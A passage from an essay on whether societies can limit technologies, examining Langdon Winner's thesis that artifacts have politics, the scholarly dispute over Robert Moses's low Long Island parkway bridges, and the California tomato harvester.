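# Whether and how societies can set limits on technological development

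## The question of limits and Winner's argument

A society sets a limit on a technology when it decides not to develop or use it, or to do so only within set bounds. States have renounced biological weapons by treaty. In the 1970s biologists halted some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different organisms. Some American towns have turned away data centres. Public argument over such decisions mostly concerns safety, cost and environmental damage. Political theorists have also raised concerns about how a technology affects the distribution of power among the people who live with it.

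The American political theorist Langdon Winner gave that concern what is probably its best-known statement. In the preface to *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), he asked how people can limit modern technology "to match our best sense of who we are" and the kind of world they would like to build. He expected readers to call the question "antitechnology" and rejected the label, pointing out that a critic of novels does not have to be against literature. His answer, in outline, is that technologies help settle who holds power over whom, so choosing which ones to build or refuse is a political decision even when it looks like a technical one.

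### The views Winner writes against

Most people usually hold what philosophers call the neutral-tool view, that technologies are good or bad only because of how people use them. A knife, for example, can slice a loaf or stab a passer-by. Winner traces this view to a habit of separating the making of technology, which concerns engineers, from its use, which looks like an occasional and harmless matter of picking a thing up and putting it down. He objects that many technologies reorganise the activity they serve. A robot in a factory, for example, changes what counts as work there. In the America of the 1980s, anyone could switch off a television set but nobody could escape television's influence, because people talked about it at work and at school and many homes used it to keep children occupied.

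Technological determinism, at the other extreme, holds that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Winner expects readers to take him for a determinist, but he rejects the doctrine because it leaves no room for the real choices that come up while a technology is taking shape. He is puzzled that people make so few of those choices knowingly, a condition he calls technological somnambulism, or sleepwalking. People judge a device by whether it works better than the last one, turns a profit or saves trouble, and discover the larger social changes it brings only afterwards. He has the same complaint about technology assessment, the official practice of forecasting an innovation's "impacts", since the forecasters usually take its arrival for granted. If determinism were true, societies would have no decision to make about limits, but people who now make these choices unknowingly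 could start to make them deliberately.

Many social scientists hold instead that technology hardly matters compared with the social or economic system around it. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard scholar of science policy, came close to this position at a 1979 conference that Winner also attended. In the discussion printed in *Modern Technology* (1980), by Baker, Brooks and colleagues, he suggested that technology is disastrous where it enters a society with weak values and little sense of collective welfare. Winner thinks this view is partly right, because someone who studies only "the computer and its social impacts" will miss who paid for the computer and why. Taken literally, though, the view implies that an investigator who has found the powerful people behind a machine can learn nothing more by studying the machine. Winner wants to study artifacts (made things of any sort, from a bridge to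 a software system) as well as social forces. In the preface to the second edition of his book, Winner (2020) recalled that many social scientists had dismissed his question as a blunder, though he thought his heresy was by then becoming a truism.

### Two ways for an artifact to have politics

Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* first appeared in *Daedalus* in 1980. Winner defines "politics" as "arrangements of power and authority in human associations", together with what people do within those arrangements. This definition does not involve parties or opinions, so a bridge can have politics if it helps determine where people may go or who has authority over whom. He uses "technology" to mean all of modern practical artifice, but prefers the plural, "technologies", for particular pieces or systems of hardware. This usage excludes broader notions such as the French social theorist Jacques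 Ellul's "technique".

An artifact has politics in the milder sense when its design or arrangement settles an issue in a community. Winner's most famous example is the low parkway bridges of Long Island, and his most detailed is the Californian tomato harvester. Another concerns Cyrus McCormick II, who in the mid-1880s spent about $500,000 on pneumatic molding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. He was fighting the iron molders' union at the time, and unskilled men could run the new machines. The castings were worse and cost more. The company abandoned the machines after three years, but by then it had destroyed the union. Winner takes the story from the historian Robert Ozanne and uses it to show that efficiency does not explain every innovation. The story supports that point well, but it is a less clear example of an artifact having politics, since a defender of the neutral-tool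 view could reply that McCormick simply put a machine to a bad use.

The experience of disabled people is a better example. In the 1970s disabled Americans organised to point out that many ordinary things, including buses, buildings, sidewalks and plumbing fixtures, kept them out of public life. Nobody had planned this. The designs came from long neglect, and they excluded disabled people whatever any bus driver or building owner intended. Once the public accepted that justice required a remedy, designers and builders changed many of these things. A similar bus with a different door had different consequences, and this flexibility is characteristic of the milder sense.

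Winner also considers the stronger claim that some technologies are inherently political, meaning that they require, or strongly favour, a particular political arrangement however people design them. He finds such claims more troublesome than the examples of the bus and the sidewalk, and more central to the issue. He asks two questions to sort them.

One distinction in Winner's argument is whether a technology requires a particular political arrangement or is only strongly compatible with it. "Requires" here means practical necessity, as a car needs wheels to move. The atomic bomb is Winner's plainest example. Because the weapon is so lethal, any state that keeps one, whether a democracy or a dictatorship, must put it under a rigid chain of command. Advocates of solar energy make only the weaker claim that solar power suits a democratic society, since it makes sense to spread the equipment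 widely and local people can understand and run it.

The other question is whether the arrangement lies inside the technical system or in the society around it. When Friedrich Engels wrote that cotton mills impose discipline, he meant discipline inside the mill. The solar advocates are talking about the towns and citizens outside the energy system. Combining the two questions gives four kinds of claim, and each needs its own evidence.

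| | Inside the technical system | In the society around it |
|---|---|---|
| The technology requires the arrangement | An atomic bomb needs a strict chain of command | Plutonium fuel, some argue, would force the state to watch ordinary citizens in order to prevent theft |
| The technology is strongly compatible with it | Railways and refineries work readily under a managerial hierarchy | Solar power suits local self-government |

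People who argue about technology easily confuse these categories. The business historian Alfred Chandler held that railways had required managerial hierarchies, which is a stronger claim than saying the two were compatible. Winner grants that many large systems are highly compatible with central control but leaves open whether they require it. Others, he notes, cite car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as evidence that they do not. He does not think evidence alone could settle the question. To say that a refinery "needs" a hierarchy is to say that it will not run quickly, cheaply and safely enough without one, and how much speed or cheapness to give up for workers' self-government is a moral question. In practice, he observes, people tend to accept the claim of necessity before anyone has weighed it. He is also cautious about the claim that solar power suits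 a democratic society, because he expects the social results to depend on which hardware people build and which institutions deliver the power.

Winner's own position is "both/and". Some technologies are flexible and some are not, and a single system can have both flexible and intractable parts. Disputes about a technology are often about which of these descriptions fits it.

### Choosing, and choosing early

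Societies face two kinds of choice about a technology. They can decide whether to have it at all, as Americans did with the supersonic airliner and the antiballistic missile. Once they have decided to adopt it, they can argue about its features, such as the route of a power line and the shape of its towers, or who gets access to a new computer system. The argument over features may settle most of what matters politically when a technology is flexible, but it settles little when the technology is inherently political, because every version brings the same political arrangement. In that case, the decision that matters is whether to adopt it. In his earlier book, *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) wrote that employing something at all "far outweighs" how one employs it, and he called the hope for some better implementation largely misguided. His 1980 essay gives design much more weight.

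Winner compares both kinds of choice to lawmaking. He claims that technology is itself legislation, because it fixes the conditions under which people live for generations, whereas most reformers think that technology needs legislation. The framers of the US Constitution argued at length in 1787 about how to divide power. The founders of railways, electrical grids and broadcasting networks answered some of the same questions (how large an organisation should be, who gives orders, how centralised control should be) while thinking about profits and efficiency. One result, according to Winner, is that large technical organisations have power over the bodies meant to control them, for instance when an industry captures its regulator. Anyone who hopes to limit an established technology will face this problem.

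The comparison is imperfect, because a legislature can quickly repeal a law but can't remove a highway just by voting. But this strengthens Winner's point, since it makes the highway more lasting than the law. He holds that people have the widest choice when they first introduce a technology. After that they invest money, install equipment and form habits, and "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes". This is usually called lock-in. The nuclear chemist Glenn Seaborg had written that people can tear down or modify technology at will, because they made it. In *Autonomous Technology* Winner called this almost pure fantasy. He observed that societies add new technologies and junk obsolete ones, but hardly think of dismantling a working system.

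Winner argues that a society must enforce its limits at "the genesis of each new technology", before choices harden. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, identified the difficulty with acting this early. To avoid a technology's bad effects, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology, and they can seldom do both at once. While the technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its consequences to justify changing it, and by the time the consequences are plain, it has become hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes this later difficulty to constituencies that have formed around the technology and want it to continue. Collingridge also stressed entrenchment, in which other technologies come to depend on the first. His "dilemma of control" remains a standard reference in the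 field, and Genus and Stirling re-examine it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* in light of current concerns about responsibility and accountability in innovation.

The dilemma is awkward for Winner, who asks people to judge a technology when they have the least evidence. He has a partial reply, since the things he wants people to ask about, such as who will own a system, how large it must be and who will control it, are often visible in the plans years before anyone can count illnesses or lost jobs. That seems right for a bomb or a power grid. It is much less convincing for television, since by Winner's own account none of the inventors intended it as a universal babysitter.

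Another reply is to build things that people can still change later. Collingridge favoured this, and Winner had suggested something close to it in 1977 in three maxims for designers. Non-experts should be able to understand a technology, it should be flexible enough to leave no permanent and irreversible mark on people's lives, and it should be judged worse the more dependency it creates. Winner put these forward without much confidence, admitting that they had "overtones of utopianism", partly because existing technologies were already in place.

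### Which reasons count

A government that refuses a technology has to give reasons, and Winner thinks the stock of acceptable ones is small. By the 1980s, he writes, many people were willing to consider limiting a technology if it:

1. threatens public health or safety;
2. threatens to exhaust a vital resource;
3. degrades air, land or water;
4. threatens species or wilderness that ought to survive;
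5. causes social stresses and strains of an exaggerated kind.

Winner accepts all five but objects that they leave out power, freedom and justice unless the harm is extreme. He illustrates this with a story about some colleagues who had studied electronic funds transfer, which was then new. They concluded that it could shift financial power from small banks to large national and international ones. It also raised privacy problems. When they asked him how to make scholars and policy makers take notice, he advised them to show that heavy exposure to the technology causes cancer in laboratory animals.

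Winner argues that critics who want a hearing learn to restate concerns about power in the language of health or efficiency, and the original concern gets lost. His example is Amory Lovins, who in the 1970s advocated a "soft path" of small-scale and renewable energy. Lovins warned that conventional energy systems bring technocracy and repression, but he rested his public case on the finding that the soft path was also cheaper. Winner asks what Lovins would have said if it had cost more. This is a little hard on Lovins, who had good reason to use an argument that was both persuasive and, he believed, true. Still, a public that has only heard the argument from cost will have no reply when the more oppressive system is cheaper.

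Winner instead wants technological change to take place under "the political wisdom of democracy". Before a society adopts a new system, citizens or their representatives would examine the social contract that comes with it, including who gains and loses power and whether the conditions it creates are compatible with equality and justice. Solar electricity was his example of a choice that was still open. Engineers could build central solar farms, neighbourhood installations or panels on individual roofs. He thought a society might reasonably prefer a version that spread control more widely even if its electricity was not the cheapest, though he did not ask anyone to make exorbitant sacrifices. He advises people to exclude a technology altogether if it is inherently political and the arrangement it brings is incompatible with the society they have chosen.

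All this depends on institutions where experts and citizens regularly debate such questions, and Winner gives no design for them. He does not explain who decides when citizens disagree, or what happens when a neighboring country goes ahead. A review of the second edition in The Hedgehog Review called the book a "noble failure" on this point, since no such grand institutions had appeared in more than thirty years. Winner reached much the same verdict in 2020, writing that hopes for such institutions had been consistently rebuffed.

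Winner had earlier proposed a more modest approach in *Autonomous Technology*, "epistemological Luddism", named after the English textile workers who smashed machines during the industrial revolution. A group agrees to give up a technology, such as the car or the telephone, for a time and studies the discomfort that follows. Its members then ask what the technology did for them and whether they want to go back to using it as before. An office or a school could do the same by unplugging a crucial link and studying the confusion. Winner even suggested that the best experiments would come from not repairing systems that were already failing. *Epistemological Luddism* (Nordmann, 2021) quotes a 2020 interview in which he described the exercise as a set of "tiny, modest steps" and said he had asked students to go a week without a technology they depended on.

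The idea has some merit as an answer to Collingridge, because it is a way of learning about a technology that has already locked in. The problem is its scale. A student who goes without a telephone for a week while everyone else still has one learns something about her own habits, but not how a country would manage without telephones.

### The argument step by step

Winner never presents his argument as a list of premises. The rough reconstruction below does, and notes who would object to each step.

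1. Technologies shape what people do and who holds power over whom. Defenders of the neutral-tool view deny this and put the whole effect down to use.
2. Part of that effect comes from features of the artifact and not only from the society that made it. Those who think that only the social system matters deny this. Social constructivists, who hold that the groups that interpret and shape a technology settle what it is and does, reject at least the idea of an inherently political technology. *Critical Constructivism*, which draws on the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, insists that alternative designs exist.
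3. People have a real choice about whether to adopt a technology and in what form. Determinists deny this.
4. The choice is widest at the beginning and narrows as money, equipment and habit accumulate. Anyone who thinks, with Seaborg, that people can rebuild their technologies at will denies this.
5. People can know enough at the beginning to choose well. Collingridge's dilemma counts against this premise, which Winner needs and hardly defends.
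6. A decision that fixes lasting arrangements of power deserves the deliberation that citizens give to a law, on grounds that include freedom and justice. Those who would leave such decisions to markets, engineers or cost-benefit analysis deny this.

It follows that deciding which technologies to build, in what form, and which to refuse is a political task. Restraint therefore needs no special justification, just as voting down a bill needs none. But this does not show that restraint can work. Someone could accept all six premises and still think it hopeless, because rival firms or states will build whatever one society declines. Only the record of actual attempts can settle whether restraint is feasible.

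### Bans, moratoria, phase-outs and caps

Winner writes of limits in general, but different kinds of limits require different things of a society. Suppose a government wants less nuclear power. It could impose a ban, which forbids reactors outright with no end date. It could declare a moratorium, a temporary halt on new reactors that ends on a set date, such as ten years from now, or when a condition is met, such as the discovery of a safe way to store the waste. It could plan a phase-out, the withdrawal of a technology already in use, by closing existing plants over twenty years. Or it could set a cap, which allows reactors but limits their number or size.

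A ban suits the technologies Winner calls inherently political, because redesigning them would not help. It also requires the most confidence, since anyone who imposes it early is relying on a forecast. A moratorium requires less confidence and delays lock-in while people learn more. This makes it the natural response to Collingridge's dilemma, although the time is wasted if nobody does the research or if development simply moves abroad. Caps are useful where harm grows with scale, and they require continued monitoring. A phase-out has the best evidence behind it, because the technology's effects are already visible, but it usually faces the strongest opposition, because by then people's livelihoods depend on the technology.

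## The low bridges of Long Island

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* devotes only three paragraphs to the low bridges. On Long Island, which stretches east from New York City, about 200 unusually low bridges cross the parkways, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb. Winner wrote that Robert Moses, the official who built much of New York's road and park system between the 1920s and the 1970s, made them low on purpose to keep off buses, which were twelve feet tall. White families with cars could drive out for the day, while poor and Black New Yorkers, who normally used public transport, had trouble reaching Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

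The example suits Winner because nobody can attribute the exclusion to how people used the bridges. The bridges were too low for buses before the first car arrived, and they remained so after Moses lost power and died. If the story is true, it is a clear counterexample to the view that tools are neutral. Politicians and teachers still repeat it, but scholars have argued since the 1990s about whether it is true and whether Winner's argument depends on it.

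### Caro's evidence

Winner took the story from *The Power Broker* (1974), Robert Caro's Pulitzer-winning biography of Moses. The only source Caro's notes list for the order to build low is Sidney Shapiro, a close associate of Moses and a former chief engineer of the Long Island State Park Commission. According to *Robert Moses and the saga of the racist parkway bridges*, a 2021 Washington Post fact check, Shapiro gave Caro 100 hours of interviews on condition that Caro use nothing while Shapiro was alive. Shapiro died in 1972.

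Caro also quoted Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who noticed how low one bridge looked while driving along a parkway decades after it opened. He bought a yardstick at the next exit, measured another bridge at eleven feet at the curb, and decided that Moses had meant to stop buses. Koppelman's account is good evidence that the bridges were low, but he inferred the reason from the height. So the evidence for Moses's motive is Shapiro's word. Shapiro was describing an instruction he had received himself, but he was recalling it some forty years later.

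Caro's text is more careful than most retellings of it. He presented the low bridges as part of an effort to keep poor and lower-middle-class families out of the state parks, and he wrote that they forced buses onto local roads, which made the trip long and tiring. He described separate measures against Black visitors in particular. Buses needed permits to enter the parks, and Black groups found permits hard to get. Park staff steered Black visitors away from the best beaches. Moses kept the pool at Jones Beach icy because he believed Black people disliked cold water. Caro had two other informants for the permits and the pool, both lawyers in the city government.

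This matters for Winner's argument because, if Caro is right, officials carried out much of the racial exclusion through permits and staff instructions, which a new commissioner could have cancelled with a memo. The bridges blocked buses, so they excluded people only to the extent that those people depended on buses.

### Joerges's rebuttal

The German sociologist Bernward Joerges attacked the story in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999). He noticed that scholars had changed it as they retold it. In one German article, Moses had become an architect, his parkways had become the only roads to the beach, and Winner had discovered the low bridges himself. Joerges went back to Caro, found that the account was based on the two interviews, and concluded that no earlier evidence of Moses's intention existed. Kenneth Jackson, a historian at Columbia, told him that generations of his students had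 checked episodes in Caro's book and found many of them doubtful or tendentious.

Joerges then argued that the bridges had not sealed off the beach. A railway had run from Manhattan to Long Island since 1877, ordinary roads ran alongside and across the parkways, and Moses later built the Long Island Expressway next to them. These facts refute the claim that everyone had to use the parkways. They are much weaker evidence against Caro, who wrote that buses took the local roads, or against Winner, who claimed only that the bridges limited access. The railway is also a weak point in Joerges's argument, because he accepts that Moses vetoed the branch line to Jones Beach and doubts only that prejudice was the reason.

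He also doubts that easier access would have changed who came. Jones Beach stayed white, he says, even when many more Black New Yorkers drove cars, though he admits that his information about recent visitors may be impressionistic. He quotes a 1951 report in which Moses complained to the mayor that an 80-cent fare each way was sending low-income families to overcrowded Coney Island. That complaint is odd if Moses wanted to keep such families away, but he would not have admitted this in a report to the mayor, and he could have changed his mind over the previous quarter century.

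Joerges's best argument is that American parkways generally barred trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles anyway. The custom went back to the nineteenth century, when a parkway was a long, thin park with a carriage drive through it, and park authorities kept out heavy wagons because they damaged the surface and spoiled the calm. Joerges found one exception, the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, which admitted buses after a long fight because many visitors to George Washington's home reached the capital by rail or plane. Elsewhere, low bridges blocked vehicles that the rules already banned. American civil engineers told Joerges that raising the bridges would therefore have cost a lot for no purpose, since Long Island had many other roads.

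The ban on buses does not refute the story, however. Officials can repeal a traffic rule much more easily than they can raise a bridge, so a planner who wanted to keep buses out for good would have had a reason to build low even with the ban in place. And a rule that admits private cars but bars buses already favours people who own cars. One of Joerges's correspondents replies that working-class families could afford cheap new and second-hand cars by the time Moses began building, which made parkways far more democratic than they had been in the age of the carriage. That is a fair point, but it does not apply to families without a car.

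Joerges called Moses an undemocratic scoundrel and, like practically every member of the East Coast establishment, a "structural racist", though one who never pursued openly racist schemes. But he claimed that Moses did nothing on Long Island that other parks commissioners were not doing elsewhere.

### Campanella's measurements

If Joerges was right about that, Moses's bridges should have been about as high as other people's. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, tested this in *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* (2017). He wrote that he had always doubted the bridge story, though he had little doubt about Moses's bigotry. He measured the 20 original bridges and overpasses on the first section of the Southern State Parkway, which visitors used to reach Jones Beach. He compared them with 20 bridges, viaducts and overpasses on three parkways in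 and around Westchester County, north of the city, counting only arched structures with stone or brick facing that were standing or under construction when Moses began work. Braverman (2017), in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*, reproduces Campanella's averages in metres.

| Parkway | Opened | Structures measured | Average clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern State (Moses), eastbound | 1927 | 20 | 2.73 m (9.0 ft) |
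| Bronx River | 1925 | 7 | 2.94 m (9.6 ft) |
| Hutchinson River | 1927 | 7 | 3.08 m (10.1 ft) |
| Saw Mill River, first portion | 1926 | 6 | 3.13 m (10.3 ft) |

The Southern State bridges are, on average, about a foot lower than the 20 others. Campanella changed his mind and concluded that Shapiro had been right. He told the Post that the Westchester parkways had set most of the standards for American parkway design for years, so Moses had departed substantially from precedent.

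The measurements seriously weaken the claim that Moses did nothing unusual. They also make Shapiro more credible, since Campanella found the oddity he had described. But they can't show why Moses built the bridges low. Jackson told the Post that Caro was simply wrong, because Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of designing the bridges, had attributed their height to cost. Joerges had a different explanation, that Moses fitted each bridge to its surroundings as part of an artfully designed landscape. Either a tight budget or a taste for low arches could have produced the difference Campanella found.

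It is also unclear whether building the bridges a foot lower made any difference to buses. Peter Shulman, a historian at Case Western Reserve University, told the Post that buses today are about 9 feet 10 inches tall, but that he did not know how tall they were in the 1920s. A bus of today's height would clear the average Saw Mill bridge by about five inches, which is too little for safety. If buses were twelve feet tall, as Winner says, they would have hit the average bridge on all four parkways. A bus also has to fit under the lowest bridge on its route, and the averages don't show how low that is. Building a foot lower would have kept out additional buses only if the buses Moses had in mind were roughly nine to ten feet tall. Old manufacturers' catalogues could probably settle this.

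The height of a parkway's bridges is also evidently a poor guide to its backer's racial views. Madison Grant, who wrote the racist bestseller *The Passing of the Great Race* (1916), championed the Bronx River Parkway, yet its bridges average about eight inches higher than Moses's.

Campanella also corrected Caro in Moses's favour. Caro had written that Jacob Riis Park, in the Rockaways, excluded New Yorkers without cars, but the original site plan included places for buses to drop off passengers, and photographs from the time show buses doing so. Buses also reached Jones Beach, and the Post reproduces a 1937 schedule. The schedule disproves the claim that no bus could get to the beach, but it doesn't contradict Caro, who had said that buses went by local roads.

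On this evidence, the bridges were unusually low, and a senior engineer said that Moses wanted them low to stop buses. The claim that he did it to exclude Black people in particular is an inference from his known prejudices. It may well be correct, but Winner presented it with more confidence than the evidence supports.

### Whether the bridges have a definite effect

Social constructivists have an objection that would hold even if Moses's alleged motive were proven. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) took its approach from the sociology of science, where one school held that true and false beliefs need the same kind of explanation. A sociologist of this school would not explain the belief in X-rays by their existence and then explain the belief in N-rays, which do not exist, by social pressure. Pinch and Bijker wanted to study machines the same way,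 without assuming that the successful ones won because they worked best.

Pinch and Bijker's central idea is interpretative flexibility, which means that different social groups can see the same artifact as different things and so want different designs. In the later nineteenth century, athletic young men prized the high-wheeled bicycle as a fast and daring sports machine, while many women and older men saw a machine that would throw them on their heads. When air-filled tyres were introduced, their backers offered them as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists, who didn't mind vibration, laughed at the tyres until riders began winning on them, and then accepted them as a way to go faster. Pinch and Bijker use "closure" to mean the point at which such an argument ends and the design becomes settled.

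The British sociologist Steve Woolgar applied this way of thinking to Winner in 1991. He observed that Winner and writers like him insist that the effects of technology are contentious, but then name one effect of the bridges as if nobody could contest it, when somebody else could tell the story with a different effect. Joerges offered his rebuttal eight years later, and Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, refused to take his side either. They had a bus timetable for Jones Beach, and Berry (2015) quotes them as saying they had discussed publishing it by itself as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". They printed it at the back of the article but warned that it didn't settle the matter. They argued that siding with Joerges would imply that somebody had established what Moses really intended. They preferred to treat the tale as an urban legend that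 changes with each telling and has no final version, which makes Joerges's disproof one more telling. The article ended by describing Winner's own bridges as a construction designed to keep out interpretive arguments like theirs.

The French sociologist of science Bruno Latour gave objects a larger role than Woolgar did, but he thought their power came from their combination with other things. In a 1988 article about an automatic door-closer he wrote, half joking, that such doors discriminate against very small and very old people, furniture movers and anyone with packages. A millionaire with his arms full has the same trouble as a delivery man. By the same reasoning, a low bridge stops a luxury coach as well as a city bus. It keeps out the poor only under certain conditions, such as when poor people travel by bus, cannot afford cars and have no railway branch to use instead. If one of these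 conditions changes, the same bridge has a different effect.

Winner could accept most of this, because his milder sense of politics already concerns how a thing is arranged in a particular community. Latour's point counts against anyone who thinks the politics of a bridge can be inferred from its dimensions. It is also useful in practice, since a cheap train to Jones Beach might have undone much of the exclusion without any change to the bridges.

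Woolgar's objection is more serious for the question of limits. If every account of what a technology does is only one more story, a society can never have good grounds for refusing a technology. Winner answered the constructivists in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993). The title refers to their claim that they opened the "black box" of technology by looking inside devices that other scholars treated as sealed units. Winner complained that they showed an "almost total disregard" for social consequences. They could explain why one design was chosen over its rivals, but they rarely asked how that choice affected people's sense of themselves, their communities and their daily lives. He also objected to studying only the groups that take part in shaping a technology, because this leaves out people who have no say in it but must live with the result. A New Yorker without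 a car, for example, had no say in how Moses designed a parkway. Winner also thought constructivists offered no way to judge whether an outcome was good.

These are fair criticisms of a research programme, but they don't quite answer Woolgar, who doubted that anyone could give a definitive account of the consequences. A better answer is that people can check a contested account. Campanella measured the bridges, and someone with a timetable and an old map could work out which roads the buses took. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* mentions a bus full of high school students that crashed into an overpass on the Southern State Parkway. People can disagree about what that bridge means, but it was still too low for the bus.

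In his reply to Woolgar and Cooper, *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), Joerges denied that he had aimed to prove Winner factually wrong. He wrote that Moses's intentions played no significant role in his argument, and he counted his own version among the Chinese whispers. He said he had chosen revisionist historians "with care" in order to argue against theories that treat social order as the product of somebody's design. His real point, he wrote, was that teachers should handle such parables carefully and that Winner's general claim is doubtful for any artifact. His denial is hard to reconcile with the abstract of his first article, which declared the story counterfactual. Readers also have reason to treat his history with some caution, because he admits he picked his historians to suit his theory.

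Joerges did not accept the urban-legend label, though, because urban legends have no known author and almost never rest on traceable documents, while Winner's story has an author and a published source. He added that people who have to deal with an actual bridge must agree on some version of the problem with the politicians, experts and users involved. An account that stays ambivalent forever is impractical for them and, he thought, often boring.

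Joerges argues instead that the power of a built thing lies in who has the legitimate right to use it, and that its physical form constrains people only rarely and in trivial ways. This fits a parkway with a no-buses rule quite well, but it is a much poorer fit for stairs that keep a wheelchair user out of a building she has the right to enter.

### Pitt and the values in a bridge

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends the neutral-tool view without relying on the history. In a 2014 essay whose title begins "Guns don't kill, people kill", he argued that artifacts such as bridges neither have nor contain values. Values belong to people and move them to act. Pitt challenges anyone who disagrees to look at one of Moses's overpasses and point to the value in it, since all there is to see is stone and pavement. Answering that the bridge contains its designer's values does not help, because many people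 make decisions about any large structure, for different reasons, and the finished object does not show whose reasons counted.

The dispute over the history supports Pitt on this point. Prejudice, thrift and a liking for rustic arches could each have led to the same low bridge, and nobody has been able to tell which motive was behind it by looking at the bridge.

Anyone who says the bridge itself is literally racist has no good answer to this objection. But a thing can have politics in Winner's sense without containing a value, as long as it lets some people pass and stops others. Pitt could grant this and call it an effect, which people may then judge good or bad, so the disagreement starts to look like one about words.

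If the harm in a technology comes from its use, people can remove the harm by using it better, as they can with a knife. But a twelve-foot bus won't fit under a nine-foot bridge however people use the bridge, so someone has to rebuild the bridge, shrink the bus or find the passengers another route. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), the philosopher Boaz Miller replies to the neutrality thesis by stressing how long artifacts last. Because artifacts outlive their builders, the builders' choices continue to constrain people who may never have shared their aims. Pitt's view works best for things that a person picks up and puts down, and badly for structures that people run into whether or not they ever decided to use them.

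### Rebuilding the thesis on "forms of life"

*(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (Longo and Coeckelbergh, 2026) argues that scholars have read Winner's 1980 essay too much in isolation. The essay encouraged them to study one object at a time and look for its direct effects on particular groups. Robert Rosenberger, for example, studied benches with armrests that stop homeless people from lying down, and others have compared facial recognition software with Moses's bridges. Longo and Coeckelbergh call this the "ontic" level, the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the observable facts about particular things. They want to add an "ontological" level, which concerns the conditions that make such facts possible.

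Longo and Coeckelbergh draw on another of Winner's papers, "Technologies as Forms of Life". The phrase "forms of life" comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that speaking a language is part of a shared way of living. Winner applied it to telephones, cars and electric light, which people start out using as tools and later can hardly imagine living without. Longo and Coeckelbergh combine this with the political theorist Hannah Arendt's idea that made things lie between people and both connect and separate them, as a table does with those who sit around it. On this reading, Moses's bridges blocked certain trips and also helped to make a world in which segregation was part of an ordinary way of life.

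A bridge's power to discriminate depends on its context. Coeckelbergh lists four background conditions that shape what any technology means: language, social relations, human bodies and material infrastructure. For instance, a road system can help divide one group from another only if people already have words for "black" and "white" and live in relations that give those words force. These conditions cover much of what Latour said about connections. Longo and Coeckelbergh also think that a bridge can discriminate consistently only because it stays the same from year to year. A social media algorithm keeps changing in response to its users, so they conclude that it has politics in a different and less settled way.

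Their account has the advantage of not depending on what Moses intended, and it explains why most drivers never notice the bridges. But they repeat Winner's story of segregation and cite neither Caro nor Joerges. Critics dispute that the bridges affected who went where, and without evidence that they did, one cannot say that they helped make segregation ordinary. The idea is also too broad to help much with decisions about limits. If every durable artifact helps to make a world, then the railway and the local roads did too, and a community still needs another way to decide which of them it should refuse.

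### Winner's claim without the story

Winner's general claim does not depend on intent. He said so in 1980, explaining that he had begun with almost conspiratorial examples because the point is easiest to understand when someone has a purpose. Neglect was enough to shut disabled people out of buses and buildings. Even if Moses thought only about money and scenery, his bridges would still have blocked tall buses, and a family that depended on buses would still have taken the slow road to the beach. Intent does matter for deciding whether to blame Moses, and for the narrower claim that a planner can deliberately build an unequal relationship into a structure and have it work as planned. The bridges are weak evidence for that claim, because both the plan and its effect on who visited Jones Beach remain uncertain.

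The argument also doesn't need this example. In the same exchange among historians of technology that Berry took part in, James Sumner suspected that most readers who learn the idea from the bridges then notice enough other cases to stay convinced even if somebody disproved the story. He is probably right, but their conviction isn't very reassuring, because a vivid story can also make people see its pattern where it isn't. Joerges warned teachers about parables for this reason. A defender of Winner does better to rely on cases where the effect is plain, like a flight of steps or a bench with armrests.

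The bridges do support a more modest point about limits, which hardly depends on Moses's motives. A rule against buses also limits a technology, but on the Mount Vernon parkway the bus companies argued until they got an exception. On Long Island, even if they had won that argument, they would still have needed the bridges rebuilt. New York's parkways remain closed to vehicles taller than about 7 feet 10 inches.

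## The tomato harvester in California

Winner's most detailed example, the tomato harvester, does not depend on anyone's secret motives. Between 1963 and 1968, California's canning-tomato growers switched almost entirely to a harvesting machine that researchers at the state university had developed. Farm workers later sued the university to stop it from spending public money on more such machines.

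### A machine and a tomato to fit it

Before the mechanical harvester, crews of pickers went through each field three or four times, putting the ripe tomatoes into boxes and leaving the green ones for later. The harvester goes through once. It cuts each plant off at the ground, shakes the fruit loose and moves it along conveyor belts, where workers riding on the machine throw out the bad tomatoes. The rest fall into bins and go to the cannery.

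Ordinary tomatoes could not survive machine harvesting. Jack Hanna, a vegetable specialist at the University of California, Davis, and Coby Lorenzen, an engineer, began work on the problem in 1949 (de la Peña, 2013). Some of Hanna's tomatoes squashed against the blades. Others clung to the vine until the shaker pulped them, or collapsed in the bins under other tomatoes. Hanna had to learn to "look at a plant mechanically", which meant putting flavour and appearance second. He also needed plants whose fruit ripened all at once, since the machine destroyed the plant as it picked. Miyao and Hartsough (2010) list this concentrated fruit set among the traits he selected for, along with fruit firm enough to withstand bruising. In 1959 the two men had a thick-skinned, oval tomato, the VF-145, and a machine that could pick it.

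Growers were slow to buy the machine at first, but its use then spread quickly. In 1963 about 60 harvesters picked 1 percent of the state's canning tomatoes, and by 1968 more than 1,450 picked 95 percent.

### Bias without a plot

Winner reports that the harvester cut costs by about $5 to $7 a ton compared with picking by hand. But each machine cost more than $50,000, which only a large grower could justify. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the state's tomato output rose substantially. Winner cites an estimate that mechanisation had directly eliminated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s.

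Small growers faced other difficulties besides the harvester's price. De la Peña writes that the machine needed flat land and steady irrigation, so tomato growing moved towards Fresno, and that growers had to learn new planting schedules and new ways of using pesticides. Farmers who had grown a few tomatoes on the side stopped growing them.

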